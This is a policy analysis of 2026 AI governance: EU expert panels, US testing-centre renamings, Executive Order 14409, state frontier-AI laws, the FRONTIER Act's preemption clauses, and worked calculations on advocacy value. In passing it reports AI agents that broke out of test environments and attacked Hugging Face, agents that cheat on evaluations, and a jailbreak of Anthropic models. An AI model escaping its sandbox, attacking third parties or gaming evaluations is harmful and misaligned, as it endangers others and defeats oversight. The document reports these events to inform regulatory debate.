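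A small group did shape the result after the Act passed. Anderljung, whose paper RCG had cited, became a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the Safety and Security chapter. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, an Austrian AI researcher, each chaired another. All three now sit on the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that can formally warn the AI Office about a model, which can prompt the Commission to put the model in the top tier. The European Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who formerly ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, as its vice-chair. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss the loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement.

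The panel also includes specialists in law, ethics and online misinformation, and no country may have more than three members. Civil society and industry have a separate Advisory Forum with 174 members, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*. One of the forum's two chairs comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group. Unlike the panel, the forum cannot issue formal warnings about particular models, so the experts most concerned with extreme risks have the more useful position.

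The tier is fairly secure because removing it would take a new law, but its focus on catastrophe is much less secure. A recital and a voluntary code name weapons and loss of control, while the binding articles mention only systemic risk. Panel members serve renewable terms of 24 months, and the Commission can revise the code without a vote in Parliament. A future AI Office with different priorities could put discrimination back on the mandatory list, or shorten the list to please industry, without amending the Act.

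## Do shared measures drift toward their largest constituency?

Political scientists would call a shift of priorities at the EU's AI Office "drift", meaning that a policy comes to do something different after enactment while its stated purpose stays the same. They have described several ways this happens, and a safeguard against one can make another worse.

### Officials, later majorities and the passage of time

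Bureaucratic drift happens when officials run a programme differently from how the legislators who created it intended. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in the late 1980s why legislators often can't stop it. Suppose a law sets up an office to test AI models. The House wants it to spend 40 percent of its effort on hacking, the Senate wants 60 percent, and they settle on 50. Officials who would prefer 90 percent can safely go to 60, because the Senate has what it wanted and will block any attempt by the House to pull them back. The further apart a law's backers are, the more room officials have, so a measure with a very broad coalition is especially exposed to drift.

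Coalitional drift, which Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described in 1989, happens when a later majority wants something different from the majority that passed a law and steers the programme through budgets, appointments and hearings, often without changing the law's text. It can happen even when officials follow orders. Horn and Shepsle pointed out that guarding against this drift conflicts with keeping officials obedient. An agency that answers closely to politicians will follow each new majority, while one with strong protection from them can follow its own preferences.

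Policy drift occurs when a rule stays the same but its effects change because circumstances do. Jacob Hacker developed this account in 2004 to explain how American social programmes came to protect people less although Congress had not repealed them. For example, Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour after 2009 while prices rose, so it bought less each year. Opponents can weaken such a policy by blocking updates, without winning a vote against it.

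These accounts predict different winners when several camps support a measure for different reasons. If officials cause the drift, the measure moves toward what they know and care about. If later majorities cause it, the direction changes with elections. If time causes it, people who want the rule to cover less will gain. None of the accounts predicts that the largest constituency wins just by being large.

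Vague terms make this drift easier. In practice, the people who attend the meetings, pay for the work or do it will decide what "severe risk" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing office divides $10 million equally among hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and discrimination. A security agency then offers another $15 million for hacking tests. Hacking now gets 70 percent of the money, though the other three areas still have $2.5 million each. If the agency also sends its own engineers, the other three areas lose nothing. If the office has to move half of its other testers onto hacking tests, testing in the other areas shrinks by half, even though no official decided that they mattered less.

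### How the American testing centre changed

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was calmer about the change, which MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described as the same core mission under a new name.

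By autumn 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's web page of the same name describes it as industry's main contact point in government. Its tests are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to assess foreign models and guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The list of risks omits discrimination, and it omits loss of control, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens. The staff have not dropped loss of control entirely, since the centre's research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

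Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute kept working on how people might lose control of AI, and that July it launched a £15 million alignment research programme. The shift to security therefore pushed out the ethics camp's concerns much more than the catastrophe camp's.

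Strictly speaking, neither renaming was drift, because ministers announced the new purpose openly. The American case is still close to what Horn and Shepsle described. A new administration wanted something else from an existing programme and could change it without Congress, because no statute had fixed the programme's mission. The same applied to the centre's testing agreements with companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said it had renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

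### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of powerful models before their release. It scaled back a draft that he had refused to sign on 21 May, reportedly because David Sacks objected, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the main roles to the Treasury and two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and the NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive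 it. The Commerce Department, which has the testing centre, only has to be consulted. The order rules out any licensing requirement and provides no new money.

The order does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or discrimination. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted an apparent shift from the AI safety concerns of Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had rescinded, to AI security. It also warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out or officials define covered models too narrowly.

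Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, so the review may be broader than the order. However, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) described the finished tests as measures of hacking ability.

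Three features of the review limit what it can do about catastrophe. A hacking benchmark measures what a model can do, so two equally skilled models get the same score even if only one of them breaks out of its test environment and attacks a third party. Axios reported that officials also asked companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. And the framework excludes open models, the only ones that a developer can't recall after release. This exclusion will matter more as open models catch up with closed ones, even if the framework's text stays the same, which is an example of what Hacker calls policy drift.

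It is harder to say who shaped the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia were among the companies at the August meeting, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. But officials were showing them a finished document, so attendance is weak evidence of influence. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that outsiders could not judge the benchmarks or see which organisations had helped write the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

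### The senators' letter

On 3 August, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the officials in charge. They objected most to the June export-control directive against Anthropic's models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone within hours. It then negotiated privately with Commerce for eighteen days over what officials later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. In the letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), the senators asked for a statute and posed nine questions, including what standards officials use, which laws allow them to restrict a model, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can contest a decision.

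The episode makes the review look less voluntary. The order forbids a licensing requirement, but a company that has watched a rival lose its best products for eighteen days has good reason to cooperate, including with requests that aren't in any published rule.

The senators argued almost entirely from national security and competition with China. They mentioned misalignment once, near the end, and never mentioned discrimination. This was probably sensible given their audience, but it also suggests how a security programme can narrow debate, because even critics who want it opened up have to argue in its terms.

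In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for the records on 1 September. Its complaint (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026) points out that the order never defines the models it covers.

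### Whose harms fill the incident files

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have built since 2020, accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves AI. That definition is broad enough to include the events that catastrophe researchers care about, but the entries come mainly from news reports, so the database mostly holds what journalists can see. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023, and gave as examples deepfaked intimate images and a chatbot allegedly involved in a teenager's suicide. Near misses inside laboratories rarely get in, because somebody has to disclose them first.

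Federal officials are building a different collection. Executive Order 14409 requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. The clearinghouse is useful against AI-enabled hacking, but it records flaws in software rather than what AI systems have done. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget.

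The state transparency laws are too new to show much drift. California's SB 53 had its first public test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that much hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was about a catastrophic risk, as legislators had intended, but it turned on a vague sentence that OpenAI had written and was also able to interpret.

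Attorneys general may pull these laws toward consumer protection. Fifteen of them had asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack by early August, months before California's attorney general sued the company under older laws, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* (2026). Lawyers who usually pursue deceptive advertising will naturally look for false promises more than for dangerous plans.

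The programmes now cover quite different dangers:

| Danger | Executive Order 14409 | CAISSI's stated focus | AI Incident Database | State transparency laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | When news outlets report it | At catastrophic scale |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not named | Yes | Rarely | At catastrophic scale |
| Loss of control | Not named | Not named | Rarely | At catastrophic scale |
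| Discrimination | Not named | Not named | Often | No |

Overall, the shared measures have moved toward whoever supplies their material. Federal testing follows the priorities of the security agencies and the president they answer to, and the public database follows press coverage. I see little sign of bureaucratic drift, since the testers have mostly done what the administration asked.

### What the security camp brings

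Advocates of catastrophe prevention might still benefit from a security programme. Two of the three dangers in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk are weapons and cyberattacks, and a tester's discovery that a model can break into a power company's network matters to both camps.

Some tests are also impossible without security agencies. A private evaluator can't legally hold the secrets of nuclear weapon design, so it can't tell whether a model has revealed one. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, to test its models and build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. The NSA likewise knows far more than any think tank about how foreign hackers work.

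Money is a less certain benefit. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. Some people quoted in the report hope that moving closer to the White House will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Others fear that officials will change or bury its findings to suit the technology industry.

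Recent events give the second group more evidence. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. NIST's director has filled in since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, and Congress began asking why in August. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to the White House's science and cyber chiefs. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce, which is plausible for a programme spread over so many agencies. Closer control makes it harder for staff to pursue their own agenda, but it also means that the tests will follow each new president's priorities.

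### Safeguards that a law could contain

An executive order is a weak foundation for any of this, because the next president can revoke it and Order 14409 expressly gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the testing centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately each year. But a later administration could not rewrite a mission set by statute as easily as Commerce changed this one.

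Naming the risks in the law would do the most to prevent vague terms from coming to mean only one camp's concerns. If the statute lists loss of control, the centre has to test for it or explain to Congress why it has not. But vague wording helps camps agree, as Sunstein saw, and a fight over the list could end with a majority striking out loss of control, which would be worse than never mentioning it. A fixed list also goes out of date. Few legislators in 2023 would have thought to include AI agents that break into other companies during tests, so the law needs a catch-all category and a regular review by somebody who can change the list.

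A separate budget line protects work that has no rich sponsor. If Congress reserved $3 million of the centre's $10 million for work on loss of control, managers could not move that money to hacking tests when the NSA asked for help. A later Congress could still cut the line, but it would have to do so in public.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes independent assessors to address a different problem, which is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centres could catch technical errors, but the defence department sponsors them, so they seem unlikely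 to object that the programme tests too much for hacking and too little for anything else.

Congress could also try to protect the centre's director from dismissal. But in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Horn and Shepsle's warning also applies, because a director whom nobody can remove may drift in their own direction.

Required reports avoid most of that trade-off, because they leave elected officials in charge and let everybody else see what they are doing. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators rarely patrol agencies themselves and mostly wait for affected groups to raise the alarm. Groups can't raise the alarm about a secret framework. A useful report would list each risk named in the law, including those the centre did nothing about, with what it tested and how much it spent. Classified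 details would go in an annex for Congress. Preparing the report would take a few weeks of staff time. Under such a rule, the centre could not have stopped publishing in 2026 without missing a legal deadline.

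## Do modest first laws lead to stronger ones or block them?

A statute would protect the American testing centre better than an executive order does, but the bills most likely to pass are usually modest. Anyone who wants stronger rules has to decide whether to support a weak bill, and that depends partly on whether passing it would make a stronger law more or less likely later.

A modest law can make the next one easier to pass. Officials who spend a year reading safety frameworks learn which promises are empty, and the reports they collect give legislators new evidence. Auditors whose income depends on the law will lobby to keep it and probably to extend it. A company that has paid to comply has less reason to fight the law and more reason to want it to bind its rivals. The "radical optionality" that Winter and Bullock recommend relies on this sequence, since governments would avoid overregulating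 now while they build the capacity to regulate competently later.

A modest law can also make a stronger one harder to adopt, an effect called lock-in. Legislators who have voted for an AI safety act can tell voters they have dealt with the problem. Other legislatures copy the text because it has already passed despite opposition, and companies that have adapted to it can ask for time to see whether it works.

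Lock-in is mainly a worry with modest laws that accomplish very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modest law would remove 10 percent of the risk of catastrophe and a strong one 50 percent, and that without the modest law the strong one has a 30 percent chance of passing. Holding out for the strong law removes 15 percent of the risk on average. Passing the modest law removes 10 percent right away, and the strong law could still remove another 40. Passing it is therefore better unless it cuts the strong law's chance by more than half, to below 12.5 percent. But if the modest law removes only 2 percent of the risk, a fall in the strong law's chance from 30 to 27 percent is enough to cancel the benefit.

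### What climate policy suggests

Climate researchers have studied this choice for longer. In *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling and three colleagues examined 54 countries, states and provinces that had put a price on carbon. Almost two thirds had first adopted policies that helped green industries, such as guaranteed prices for wind and solar power. Meckling and his colleagues' explanation was that such policies create companies and jobs, and that these companies and their workers profit from the shift away from fossil fuels and then campaign for stricter rules.

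Michael Pahle, Meckling and others developed the idea in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), with Germany and California as their cases. They argue that an early policy helps if it removes an obstacle to later ones, such as high costs, losses that fall on a few groups, weak institutions, or the fear that other countries will not act. Germany's subsidies helped build a worldwide solar industry, and electricity from large solar plants became about 85 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2020.

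The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only places that adopted a carbon price. Many American states subsidised or required renewable power, but Congress never passed a carbon price. A place with many environmentally minded voters may also adopt both policies without one leading to the other.

AI transparency laws also create fewer beneficiaries. The firms that test and audit models are the closest equivalent to solar manufacturers, but they are tiny compared with the companies they examine. They would profit from mandatory audits but might lose a client if a rule kept a model off the market.

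The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, who ran six experiments for *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). Some participants considered only a carbon tax. Others could also choose a nudge, a mild measure that would enroll households in renewable electricity unless they opted out. They could choose both, yet fewer people supported the tax when the nudge was on offer. The same thing happened in an experiment with people involved in policymaking. Hagmann and his colleagues concluded that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost.

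The effect disappeared when the researchers disclosed how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax look less costly, and support for the nudge did not fall. That is useful for sponsors of AI bills, who can say plainly what a transparency law leaves out, as Scott Wisor of Secure AI did when Illinois passed its audit law. But these experiments test only whether a mild option satisfies people at the moment of choice, not what happens years later, when companies have something to defend.

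### From California to Illinois and back

The AI laws passed so far show signs of both effects. California's SB 53 came first, and Governor Hochul used its text to replace most of New York's stricter act. New York kept a faster deadline for incident reports, a dedicated office to receive them and higher fines for repeat violations, but it dropped its release ban and whistleblower clause. Hochul might have demanded cuts anyway, but winning them would have been harder without a finished compromise from another large state.

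Illinois's SB 315 built on the same text, keeping California's definitions and adding the yearly outside audit that California's legislators had dropped. It is the best evidence that a modest law can lead to a stronger one, because legislators voted for it before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack could not have prompted their vote.

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes two more bills that Newsom then signed. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" by 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. Illinois has created demand for auditors, and California is starting to decide who qualifies as one. If climate policy is a guide,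 auditing firms will come to support further rules.

However, Newsom signed the bills and recommended that California require shutdown capability after the summer's break-ins. A year of experience with SB 53 can't explain much of that change, since the state had not yet published its first summary of incident reports. A modest law may have made a quick response easier by giving officials definitions and staff, but the incidents probably did more to make them want to act.

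### Would California's law do for the whole country?

Three states have passed similar laws, so one federal option is to adopt California's, SB 53. Fortune (2026) published the argument that the state laws increasingly work as national standards already, because developers follow them everywhere. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that later organised the coalition letter to the Senate, called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework, for four reasons.

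The law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also sets no minimum for those promises, and ARI noted that a company could in effect announce that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and still comply. The law contains no emergency power, and it doesn't require a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale to reduce that risk.

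The fourth reason concerns Congress more than California. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a mistake, but Congress may need years even when nearly everyone agrees on the correction, so the same wording is riskier in a federal statute than in a state one. For this reason, ARI wanted a federal agency to be able to change which models and developers the law covers and which incidents companies must report. Someone can accept this argument and still think California was right to pass SB 53.

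The case for one uniform rule also has merit. Lawfare contrasts AI with California's rules on how farmers raise pigs. A farmer can keep the pigs meant for Californian shops separate from the others, but a developer can't split a training run by state. If California regulates training, its voters in effect choose the rule for people in Texas, who have no say. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a blog post from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of rules for other digital technologies proved costly and confusing, and that a federal framework will help only if it overrides state law. A federal agency can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons, which a state emergency office doesn't have.

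Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, replies that laws like SB 53 apply to a few of the best-funded companies, for whom the expense of following several states' rules is "a rounding error". That seems right for the three frontier laws, whose definitions are nearly identical. But Weinberg doesn't address the point about training, which will become more important if states move from disclosure to standards. The patchwork argument is therefore weak against existing laws but stronger against the ones that advocates focused on catastrophic risk want next.

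Industry has its own preferred template. On 2 June 2026, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The blueprint bases its duties on "severe risk" without defining the term. A federal law of that kind would give companies a single rule and leave most of its content to be decided later.

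### What Congress has offered in return for preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal ceiling prevents states from going further, while a federal floor sets a minimum that they may exceed. Industry wants a ceiling, and since 2025 the sponsors of successive proposals have had to offer more for it:

| Proposal | Duties on developers | What states would lose | For how long |
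|---|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, mid-2025 | None | Their AI laws and regulations | Ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Published safety frameworks, audits | Rules that specifically regulate the development of a model | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same, plus minimum standards, licensed assessors and emergency orders | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | No expiry date in the clause |
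| FRONTIER Act update, November 2026 | A revised version of the July duties | Nothing above the federal minimum | Not applicable |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recalls that Senator Ted Cruz proposed the moratorium and that the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, but the effort stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) credits this request with restarting the process.

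Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" because the draft would turn what is now a floor into a ceiling.

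Seven weeks later, after narrowing the preemption clause in response to comments, the sponsors introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would go much further than any state law and would fix most of the faults that ARI had found in SB 53. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Illinois does not require an audit of the risk itself.

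The bill would also restore near misses to incident reporting. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model would count as reportable incidents even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, sale or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect when the company received it and could last 45 days. Courts normally could not review it until the secretary issued a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. An imminent catastrophic risk is defined as any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. On a natural reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster itself can be distant and fairly unlikely. Officials might therefore be able to act on a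 1 percent chance of an epidemic, although a judge could read "imminent" more strictly.

In exchange, states would lose their frontier laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the preemption clause's targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. The clause lists only disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, so a state could arguably still ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models. That would be an odd result, since Congress would have barred states from adopting the measures every camp supports while leaving them one that only catastrophe advocates used to want. A court might avoid that result by relying on another passage, which protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no duties on how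 developers train or release models.

The consumer group Public Knowledge supported the bill, according to a Trahan statement on Capitol Releases. It had also signed the September letter asking Congress to leave states free to go further, so it evidently thought the federal duties were worth accepting limits on state law. By contrast, ARI objected to preemption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It also objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no channel to report violations, although Trahan's office had promised whistleblower standards in June.

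In the Senate, the draft that John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September would also have overridden state AI laws, Stan reported. Maria Cantwell, who was not part of those talks, published six principles on 7 October. They would have NIST write enforceable standards and bar developers from releasing a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Her position had become stricter within months, since earlier that year she had co-sponsored a Republican bill that relied on voluntary testing standards. Her principles are not yet a bill, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that they may become several bills.

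Cantwell opposed Trump's order for its "overly broad preemption" but asked for a national framework. Cruz, who chairs the committee on which Cantwell is the senior Democrat, insists that a federal standard must address the patchwork of state laws. The two are closer on substance than in 2025, because Cruz now wants "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update makes the federal rule a minimum that states can exceed. This addresses safety groups' main objection but removes companies' main reason to support the bill, because OpenAI and Anthropic would take on new federal duties and keep all their existing ones in California. Republicans who joined the effort to get a single national rule may also withdraw.

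The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced. In early December the three senators' bill was still on hold, and the SAFE AI Act was only an outline. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January, and California's incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act on Newsom's recommendations that month. The delay in Congress gives the states time to add to their laws, and each addition gives industry another reason to want Congress to step in.

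### Floors, expiry dates and the power to update

Whether a modest federal law leads to a stronger one depends more on three clauses that get little public attention than on how modest the law is.

A federal law's preemption clause determines whether states may go further. If Congress had made SB 53's requirements the national maximum in late 2025, Illinois could not have added audits, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have had no state precedent for their own audit requirement. The Institute for Law & AI argues that deciding now which level of government should regulate a new technology is premature, like choosing the furniture for an office building before anyone has drawn the plans (Institute for Law & AI).

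Besides setting a floor or a ceiling, Congress can let one state go further, as it did with car emissions. In 1967 it set national rules for new cars and barred states from writing their own, but it let California apply for permission to be stricter. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards instead of the federal ones. Carmakers therefore deal with two sets of rules at most, and one state can still test a stronger rule. An AI law on this model would address much of the objection to a patchwork of state rules, but not objections to California's influence in particular.

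Whether a law expires determines which side has to persuade Congress to act. Legislators find it easiest to do nothing, so the side that benefits from inaction has the advantage. Under the June draft, the bar on state rules would have lapsed after three years unless companies persuaded Congress to renew it. The July bill had no expiry date, so the bar would have stayed unless the states persuaded Congress to repeal it.

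Tobacco law shows that an expiry date can force a new negotiation, which either side may win. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and ruled out any stronger one. It also barred officials from requiring warnings in advertisements, but only until 1 July 1969. As that date approached, the federal broadcasting regulator proposed to ban cigarette advertising on radio and television, and Congress then passed a ban itself, which took effect in January 1971. The new law also helped the industry by barring states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, this time with no expiry date.

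How well a law works over time depends on the power to update it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was supposed to let the Environmental Protection Agency ban dangerous chemicals, but in 1991 an appeals court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban because it had not met the law's demanding conditions. Congress did not rewrite those conditions until 2016. An AI law with a similar flaw would fail much sooner, because AI models change faster than the chemicals on the market.

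Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year and could tighten them. But she could only raise the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A dangerous model that takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2028, which is no longer above the threshold, and no official could lower the threshold to cover it. Jared Kaplan's figures for the Claude models suggest that this is already happening. The revenue test would also let a laboratory with no product to sell spend $10 billion on research and still escape the yearly audit.

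The ban on state rules would not shrink in the same way, because the July text applies it to any company that builds an AI model, even one with no federal duties. If a developer's efficient model fell below the threshold, the developer would have no federal duty to publish a safety framework for it or report its incidents, and no state could impose either duty.

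## How much protection against catastrophe do the shared measures provide?

Anyone who wants stronger laws has limited time and money and must choose which measure to work for. The choice depends on the value of campaigning for each one. That value is how much the measure would reduce the risk of catastrophe if it became law, multiplied by how much the campaign would raise its chance of becoming law. Giving What We Can's *Political change*, a guide for charitable donors, describes the value of advocacy in the same way and warns that it is difficult to quantify. Most of the expert surveys don't measure the reduction in risk.

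Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requiring companies to report near misses would remove 4 percent of the risk of catastrophe, and that a campaign would raise its chance of passing from 60 to 70 percent. On average, the campaign would remove 0.4 percent of the risk (4 percent × 0.10). A government power to stop dangerous models would remove 30 percent of the risk, but the same campaign would raise its chance of passing only from 5 to 6 percent, which would remove 0.3 percent on average. The campaign would therefore reduce risk more by backing the popular reporting law, even though that law, once passed, would remove less than a seventh as much risk as the power to stop models.

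If other groups are already lobbying for the reporting law, and an extra campaign raises its chance of passing by 5 points instead of 10, the value of that campaign falls to 0.2 percent and the advocate should work on the stopping power. Broad support makes a measure easier to pass but any one supporter's help less necessary.

A law must also work after it passes. AALEP, an association of lobbyists in Brussels, describes a method that estimates a campaign's overall chance of success by multiplying its chances at each remaining stage. A proposal with a 50 percent chance of reaching the agenda, then a 20 percent chance of adoption, then a 50 percent chance of proper implementation has a 5 percent chance overall, though the average of the three figures is 40 percent. Drift after enactment lowers the chance of proper implementation.

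### Reports and the power to act on them

The example valued the two measures separately, but each is worth more with the other. Officials can make little use of the power to stop a model if they don't know which models are dangerous, and an alarming report does little if the officials who read it can't act on it.

Suppose instead that the reporting law alone removes 4 percent of the risk, the stopping power alone removes 6 percent, and the two together remove 30 percent. Adding the reporting law then removes 4 percent of the original risk if there is no stopping power and 24 percent if there is. With a 5 percent chance of a stopping power, the law removes 5 percent on average, so a campaign that raises the law's chance by 10 percentage points removes an average of 0.5 percent. Adding the stopping power removes 6 percent without the law and 26 percent with it, or 18 percent on average when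 the law has a 60 percent chance. Raising the stopping power's chance by one percentage point therefore removes an average of 0.18 percent.

| Invented situation | Value of the reporting campaign | Value of the stopping-power campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Measures valued separately | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| The same, but the reporting campaign adds only 5 points | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| Measures valued together | 0.50% | 0.18% |
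| Together, with a stopping power already 40 percent likely | 1.20% | 0.18% |
| Together, with the reporting law already in force | Nothing left to win | 0.26% |

The fourth row resembles the situation in autumn 2026, when senators from both parties were drafting a power to block models. Reports become much more valuable when somebody may soon be able to act on them, so that was a good time to argue about what counts as a reportable incident. The last row is closer to California's position, except that the state's reporting law leaves out most near misses. The model also assumes that passing one measure doesn't change the chances of passing the other, which would be false if there were lock-in.

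California has begun to work on both together. *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026) describes a September order to speed up oversight, pursue independent audits and advance an emergency shutdown requirement.

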